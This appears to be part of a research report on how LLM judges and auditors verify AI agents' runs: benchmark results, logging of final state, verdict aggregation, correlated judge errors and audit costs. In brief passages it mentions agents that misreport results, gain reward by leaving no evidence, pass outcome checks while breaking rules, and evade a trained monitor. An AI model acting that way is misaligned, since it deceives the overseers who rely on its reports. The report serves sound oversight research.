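Shi and colleagues' AJ-Bench is the broadest test of judges that explore, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. It covers three abilities, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of verification question: finding outside facts (information acquisition), inspecting what the agent left behind (state verification), and checking important steps of the run (process verification). Shi and colleagues restored the final states by replaying the recorded actions, and they kept only office tasks that ended in the same state each time, which avoids many of the replay problems above.

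They scored judges by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of passed runs that had really succeeded, with recall *R*, the share of successful runs that the judge passed:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 gives no direct credit for rejecting a failed run. If half the runs succeeded, a judge that passes every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The last column of the table gives the F1 of such a judge on each set, calculated from the numbers of successes and failures that the paper's error rates imply. The search tasks have no score in this column because their labels apply to single items within an answer. All scores in the table are out of 100.

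| Tasks | Runs | GPT-5 mini | With tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | With tools | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, many items | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | – |
| Search, several steps | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | – |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 66.7 |
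| Word | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 66.7 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | |

Tools raised the average F1 by about 0.13. The paper reports an average of 0.72 with tools, but that is GPT-5 mini's score, and the mean of the two models is 0.75. The averages also count every row equally, although the office tasks supply only a fifth of the runs. Weighting the rows by their number of runs would cut GPT-5 mini's gain from 0.134 to 0.095 and leave DeepSeek's at nearly 0.14.

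On files and databases, where state questions matter most, the judges still passed many failed runs. DeepSeek with tools passed 49% of the failed file runs, about the same share as without tools. Its F1 rose because it passed 91% of the successful file runs, up from 70% without tools. It also passed 57% of the failed database runs. GPT-5 mini with tools passed 38% of the failed file runs and 35% of the failed database runs, so an auditor who mainly wants to catch failures can't rely on either judge.

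On file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading a tool's output, 37% from bad reasoning about the right evidence, and only about 7% from missing or wrong tool calls, so finding the evidence was rarely the problem. In one task, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and saw that one file from each pair was still in the old folder, but it passed the run anyway, calling the agent's reading of the task "defensible".

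Shi and colleagues also varied the judge's set-up:

- **Reasoning effort.** GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to DeepSeek.
- **Number of steps.** Raising the limit from 1 step to 32 improved the scores, with the largest gains at the low end.
- **View of the screen.** A judge could receive a screenshot, a structured text description of the screen, or both. Having both gave the best scores on Excel but the worst on Word, where GPT-5 mini fell from 76.9 with screenshots alone to 54.5.
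- **Surrounding software.** In a different agent framework, GPT-5 mini with tools scored 51.1 on searches for many items, below its score without tools.
- **Other models.** Tools helped four more models in most cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on files.

The Word results are especially uncertain because they come from 24 runs. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek with tools on Word is about 64 to 93.

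### When the judge sees only part of the trace

Software often shortens long traces before a judge reads them, so a judge may also lack evidence that the trace recorded. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect on 2,203 items from four benchmarks. They replaced part of each trace with a single summary action or with a note that another agent had done the work, or they removed older history. Seven models judged the full and shortened versions.

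Of the judgements that were correct with the full trace, 31.0% were lost with the summary action, 30.9% with the note about another agent and 20.3% with the history removed. A judgement counted as lost if it became wrong or if the judge no longer gave a usable verdict. The balance between the two depended on the judge's instructions. These are the figures for the summary action:

| What the judge could do | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
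|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Abstain if the evidence was too thin | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Request the hidden part | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Abstain, after reviewing its own first answer | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The judge in the third row could request one hidden part, and only if it needed that part to decide. Across the three ways of hiding evidence, it made a request in 37.4% of cases. The option to make a request didn't reduce its share of wrong verdicts, although the comparison is rough because each kind of judge started from a different set of correct judgements.

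On the two benchmarks where a verdict means accepting or rejecting a run, the option to ask made the judge more cautious. When part of the trace was hidden, the direct judge passed 41.3% of the bad runs it had rejected with the full trace, while the judge that could ask passed 26.2% of those it had rejected. But the judge that could ask also wrongly rejected about twice as many good runs, 13.1% against 6.6%.

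Judges probably ask for the hidden part of the record too rarely. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored it without waiting for a request, 85.5% of the lost judgements became correct again, while 5.2% of those that had stayed correct became wrong. The restored record had to be exact. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeating the question without new evidence recovered 22.5% of the lost judgements. Adding the names and order of the hidden tool calls recovered 42.8%, and adding the full record recovered 80.0%.

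A request in this study returned recorded events, not the current state of the environment. If the hidden part contained the towns agent's attempt to save its file, the judge would get back the call and the reply "success" but still not know what was in the file.

### Turning state questions into logical ones

Better logging can close that gap. The software around the towns agent could read the file back when the run ends and store its contents in the trace. Whether the file held the three rows when the run ended would then be a logical question. The software should do this rather than the agent, which could skip the step or misreport the result. Storing only a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, takes less space. A hash can show that the file matches a known version, but not how many rows an unknown version has.

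Another approach is to log every change. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated environment, only "write" actions by the agent modify the environment and count towards its goals. The checker compares those actions with the ones the task requires and ignores everything the agent read. Its verdicts matched the labels on 98% of 450 runs. Changes on an ordinary computer are harder to log, because one command can start a script that changes hundreds of files, and other people may be editing the same database.

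*The Log is the Agent* (2026) takes this further with a system that can rebuild its own state from its log. The rebuilt state would still not include a file on disk unless the log also recorded the file's contents.

Recording calls takes very little time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds for each recorded call, or 0.008% of a model call that they assumed to last 300 milliseconds. Their test covered only six incidents and used simulated model calls, and the figure doesn't include the time to copy a database. Full copies of a database take up storage and may contain customers' personal data, so a company has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

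Copying only the files and rows named in the task takes less storage, but it misses side effects, such as the agent deleting an unrelated file. A sensible compromise is to save exact copies of the relevant items before and after the run, each time with a list of all other files the agent could change and their hashes. If an unrelated file disappears or changes, the two lists will differ, and the auditor can investigate.

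## Combining the answers into a verdict

After answering every verification question about a run, an auditor usually needs an overall verdict, for example to decide whether to accept the agent's work. The strictest rule passes a run only if every answer is "yes". This suits tasks where meeting one requirement doesn't make up for failing another, such as getting both the date and the passenger's name right on a plane ticket.

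A weighted score does allow such compensation. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, annotators give each requirement *r* a weight *w*ᵣ for its importance. If *y*ᵣ is 1 when the agent's report meets the requirement and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵣ*y*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ.

If eight requirements have equal weight, a booking with the wrong name and everything else right scores 87.5%. An auditor can prevent such a high score by making some requirements compulsory and scoring only the rest. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights also give a judge's guesses as much influence as its confident answers.

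Alternatively, a language model can read all the findings and produce the verdict, as in Auto-Eval Judge's last step. The model can detect that two "no" answers have the same cause or that a fault is trivial, but nobody can recompute its verdict from the answers.

The rule for combining answers can matter more than the wording of the questions. Asgari and colleagues found that only 5.6% of correct security reports passed a set of model-written checks when a report had to pass every one. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording by a model left it unchanged. They also tested ten checks on answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. When an answer had to pass every check, 41% of the faithful answers passed. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75% passed.

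### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has eight requirements, and a judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If every answer must be "yes", a perfect run passes only when the judge gets all eight right:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

A run with one fault passes only when the judge misses the fault and gets the other seven right:

0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.035.

The rule catches faults well but rejects a third of the perfect runs. If 90 of 100 runs are perfect and 10 have one fault, the judge rejects about 30 perfect runs and 10 faulty ones, so three-quarters of its rejections are mistakes. At 89.4% per question, the best score Peng and colleagues found on coding traces, only 41% of perfect runs would pass.

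Two changes to the rule give these results, again with 95% accuracy and independent errors:

| Rule | Perfect run passes | Run with one fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be "yes" | 66% | 3.5% |
| At most one "no" | 94% | 71% |
| A "no" counts only if a second judge agrees | 98% | 10% |

Letting a run pass with one "no" is a poor remedy when single faults matter, because most runs with one fault will then pass. Adding a second judge looks much better, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

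### When errors come together

A judge's errors on different questions may also be related, for instance if it accepted the agent's confident summary. In an extreme case, the judge answers "yes" to everything in one faulty run out of 20 and makes no other mistakes. A run with one fault then passes 5% of the time, not much more than with independent errors. A run with three faults also passes 5% of the time, but with independent errors it would pass only about once in 10,000. For perfect runs, related errors make the verdict more accurate. If the judge misreads one perfect run in 20 and answers "no" to everything, 95% of perfect runs pass instead of 66%.

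The evidence on how strongly one judge's answers correlate with each other is mixed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored several traits of the same essays. After a statistical adjustment, the average remaining correlation between traits was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. Such figures depend heavily on the adjustment, since correlations for the same human raters were 0.00–0.26 under one version and 0.36–0.59 under another. Asgari and colleagues, however, could predict the share of correct reports that would pass to within 2 points by multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks, as if errors were independent. That is a weak test for some of their checklists, because a single check that fails nearly every report brings the total close to zero whether or not errors are independent.

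Errors by different judges are clearly related. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in a thousand. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Some of the shared errors may reflect disputed labels, since people disagreed about many of the items.

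Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation, the second judge in the table above would raise the pass rate of perfect runs from 66% to about 79%, rather than the 98% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

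### Keeping "unknown" apart from "no"

A "no" is a finding about the agent, while an "unknown" usually means that the auditor lacks evidence. If a report merges the two, a developer may look for a bug in the agent when the logging needs fixing. To handle unknowns, the all-must-pass rule can mark a run as failed if any answer is "no", passed if all are "yes", and incomplete otherwise. A weighted score becomes a range, with unknowns counted as "no" at the lower end and "yes" at the upper end.

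*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) warns that a plain average can be too high or meaningless when a judge often answers "Unsure". But leaving those answers out makes a judge that abstains on every hard question look accurate on the rest. You et al. therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy together with the share of cases it decided.

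There is a good argument for treating "unknown" as a failure when the verdict serves as a training reward, because an agent could otherwise gain by leaving no evidence. Sauron, the judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), marks any requirement it can't resolve within its budget as unmet. An auditor can also reject work when a requirement can't be resolved, but should still record the answer as "unknown".

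### One score or separate findings

Nobody can read a detailed report on each of several thousand runs a day. A company needs a single figure to rank agents, notice when an update has made one worse, or train the next version. Fixing the formula for that figure in advance also stops people from picking whichever finding supports the decision they already prefer.

Very different results can produce the same balanced accuracy. On the harder set in *AgentHorizon*, Qwen 3.6 27B without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools scored almost the same on this measure. But Qwen accepted 93.8% of the valid runs and rejected only 61.5% of the invalid ones, while Gemini accepted 65.6% and rejected 89.7%. Gemini is the better choice for an auditor who mainly wants to catch failures.

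Plain accuracy can mislead even more, as with the judge that always answers "yes" on RuVerBench. The checks that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so their accuracy would be 89% if nine in ten reports were flawed, but only 52% if half were.

Auditors should derive the overall verdict from separate factual, logical and state findings, and publish those findings with it, because each kind tends to go wrong for a different reason. A wrong answer to a logical question usually means that the judge misread or miscalculated something. A wrong factual answer often comes from a bad or outdated source. A state question may be impossible to answer because nobody kept a copy of the state.

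For the three towns, suppose the trace contains the pages the agent opened, but the machine shut down before anyone copied the saved file. The report could look like this:

| Kind | Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Did the agent open a source for each town before answering? | Yes | Three page requests before the answer |
| Logical | Did it record the figures on those pages? | Yes | Page texts in the trace |
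| Logical | Does the reported mean follow from the recorded numbers? | No | Code gives 44,200; the agent reported 45,200 |
| Logical | Did it call the tool that saves the file? | Yes | The call, which returned "success" |
| Factual | Does A have 41,200 inhabitants? | Yes | Official figure |
| Factual | Does B have 38,500 inhabitants? | No | Official figure of 35,800 |
| Factual | Does C have 52,900 inhabitants? | Yes | Official figure |
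| State | Did the file hold the three rows when the run ended? | Unknown | No copy of the file |

The run fails. With equal weights, it scores between 62.5% and 75%, depending on the file. The developer can see from the rows what to do: calculate the mean in code, find a better source for B, and have the software copy the file when the run ends.

### From single runs to claims about an agent

Audits of many runs can support claims of varying strength about how an agent behaves in general. Huang proposes an "assurance ledger" that lists, for each requirement, the system it applies to, the type of evidence it needs and the evidence collected so far.

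| Type of claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | No run of the system breaks the rule, under stated assumptions |
| Test suite | The rule applied often enough in a named set of runs, and no run broke it |
| Risk bound | The chance of a violation is below a stated limit, with stated confidence, for a named mix of tasks |
| Descriptive | A measured figure, such as a detection rate, with no guarantee |

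None of these answers can replace another without a further argument. A requirement is "established" if evidence of the right type meets it, "addressed" if some method in use could provide that evidence, and "unaddressed" if none could. In the telecom study, seven of the 20 rules were established on the test suite. The rule against restoring lines with ended contracts was not, because the agent broke it 30 times. Huang also considered a version of the system with a gate that blocks every call that would break this rule. The rule holds exactly in that version, provided that all calls go through the gate and the gate keeps the earlier records. The ledger needs a separate entry for each version, since the result for the gated system doesn't apply to the original one.

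A clean test result doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

No telecom run broke the rule allowing at most one tool call per message. With *n* = 456 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.66%. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so they weren't independent. Counting tasks instead of runs (*n* = 114) raises the limit to 2.6%, and even this applies only if the test tasks resemble the agent's real work.

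Two checks based on the same labels should count as one piece of evidence. Huang trained a monitor to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail the outcome check. The monitor and the outcome check both flagged 161 runs, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent. This agreement is weak confirmation because the monitor was trained on the outcome check's results. The monitor detected none of the 30 contract violations. When Huang trained it on contract violations instead, it detected 22, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

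Huang's Proposition 5 makes the underlying point precise. Let *F* be the event that a run fails the outcome check, *V* the event that it breaks a rule, and *B* the event that it breaks a rule but passes the outcome check. Every violation happens either in a run that fails the check or in one that passes it, so

Pr(*V*) = Pr(*V* and *F*) + Pr(*B*) ≤ Pr(*F*) + Pr(*B*).

If tests show that Pr(*F*) is at most 2% and Pr(*B*) is at most 3%, then Pr(*V*) is at most 5%. If each limit has 95% confidence, the combined limit has at least 90% confidence, because either of the two limits could be wrong.

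A limit on Pr(*F*) alone gives no useful limit on Pr(*V*). An agent could pass every outcome check and break a rule every time, making Pr(*F*) 0 and Pr(*V*) 1. A towns agent would do this if it always reported the right mean from memory, without opening the sources it was told to use. More outcome tests can't reveal the problem, so the auditor has to check passing runs for violations. Violations turned up in 160 of the 456 telecom runs.

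The risk limits for several rules can also be added. If ten rules each have a violation risk of at most 1%, the risk of breaking at least one is at most 10%. This holds whether or not the violations are independent, unlike the multiplication for the eight questions.

### Whether tools improve the verdict

You et al. compared five judges that carry out active checks with three that only reason about the text. In each benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

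| Judge | Active checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

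Two of the active judges beat all three text-only judges on RewardBench, one did on RM-Bench and none did on JudgeBench. Results also varied by subject. On RM-Bench, VerifiAgent scored 80.0 on maths but 41.3 on chat.

You et al. suggest that training in reasoning and preferences works well on such fixed pairs, which leave a judge little evidence to look for. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the judges differ in their models and training. Multi-Agent Verification, for example, mainly divides the work among several verifiers.

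Tools matter more when the evidence lies outside the answer. Sanayei and colleagues tested five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 personal-assistant runs that had 2,586 human-labelled requirements in total. F1 measures how well a judge finds the unmet requirements, and the costs per run are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Judge | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
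| Autorubric | Final response | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $2.35 |
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | State before and after | 0.92 | $20.58 |

Agent-as-a-Judge did worst despite having access to everything, although it scored higher on requirements about the agent's actions (0.82) than on those about outcomes (0.46). In another test, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in some runs. For faults where the agent's claims didn't match the final state, Autorubric flagged clean runs far more often than faulty ones, even with the full trace. Sauron, which compares the trace with the state, caught nearly all of these faults. Sauron's developers ran these tests, and all the runs came from one agent, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

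### What the checks cost

Sauron costs $2.98 per run, so auditing 1,000 runs a day would cost about $3,000. Some of its features save money with little or no loss of accuracy. Giving the judge the whole trace instead of letting it request parts tripled the cost and raised F1 by 0.01. Investigating each requirement separately cost 63% more and lowered F1 by 0.01. Peng and colleagues found that asking several questions in one call can lower accuracy, but Sauron groups only questions that need the same evidence and answers each one separately. Skipping its check of each claim against the source would save 40% and lower F1 by 0.03.

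Searching a whole trace for any kind of error is more expensive. On a benchmark of 148 traces, Sauron cost $841, about twice as much as Gandalf. With a cheaper model, Sauron cost $202 and still outperformed Gandalf running on the more expensive model.

Judges that only read traces can be far cheaper. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes one that locates errors in a trace with a single call to GPT-5 mini. It processed 73 runs for $0.42, compared with $2.46 for a method that makes several calls.

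*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models that return only a probability for each permitted answer. One of them, Jev, made about 5,000 judgements for six cents. Language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as these two models, often without being more accurate.

An auditor can save money by using a cheap judge first and passing its uncertain answers to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal cut-offs. The judges made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. An auditor with money for a second check should therefore spend it on new evidence, such as a census entry or the saved file, before paying another model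 to read the same text.
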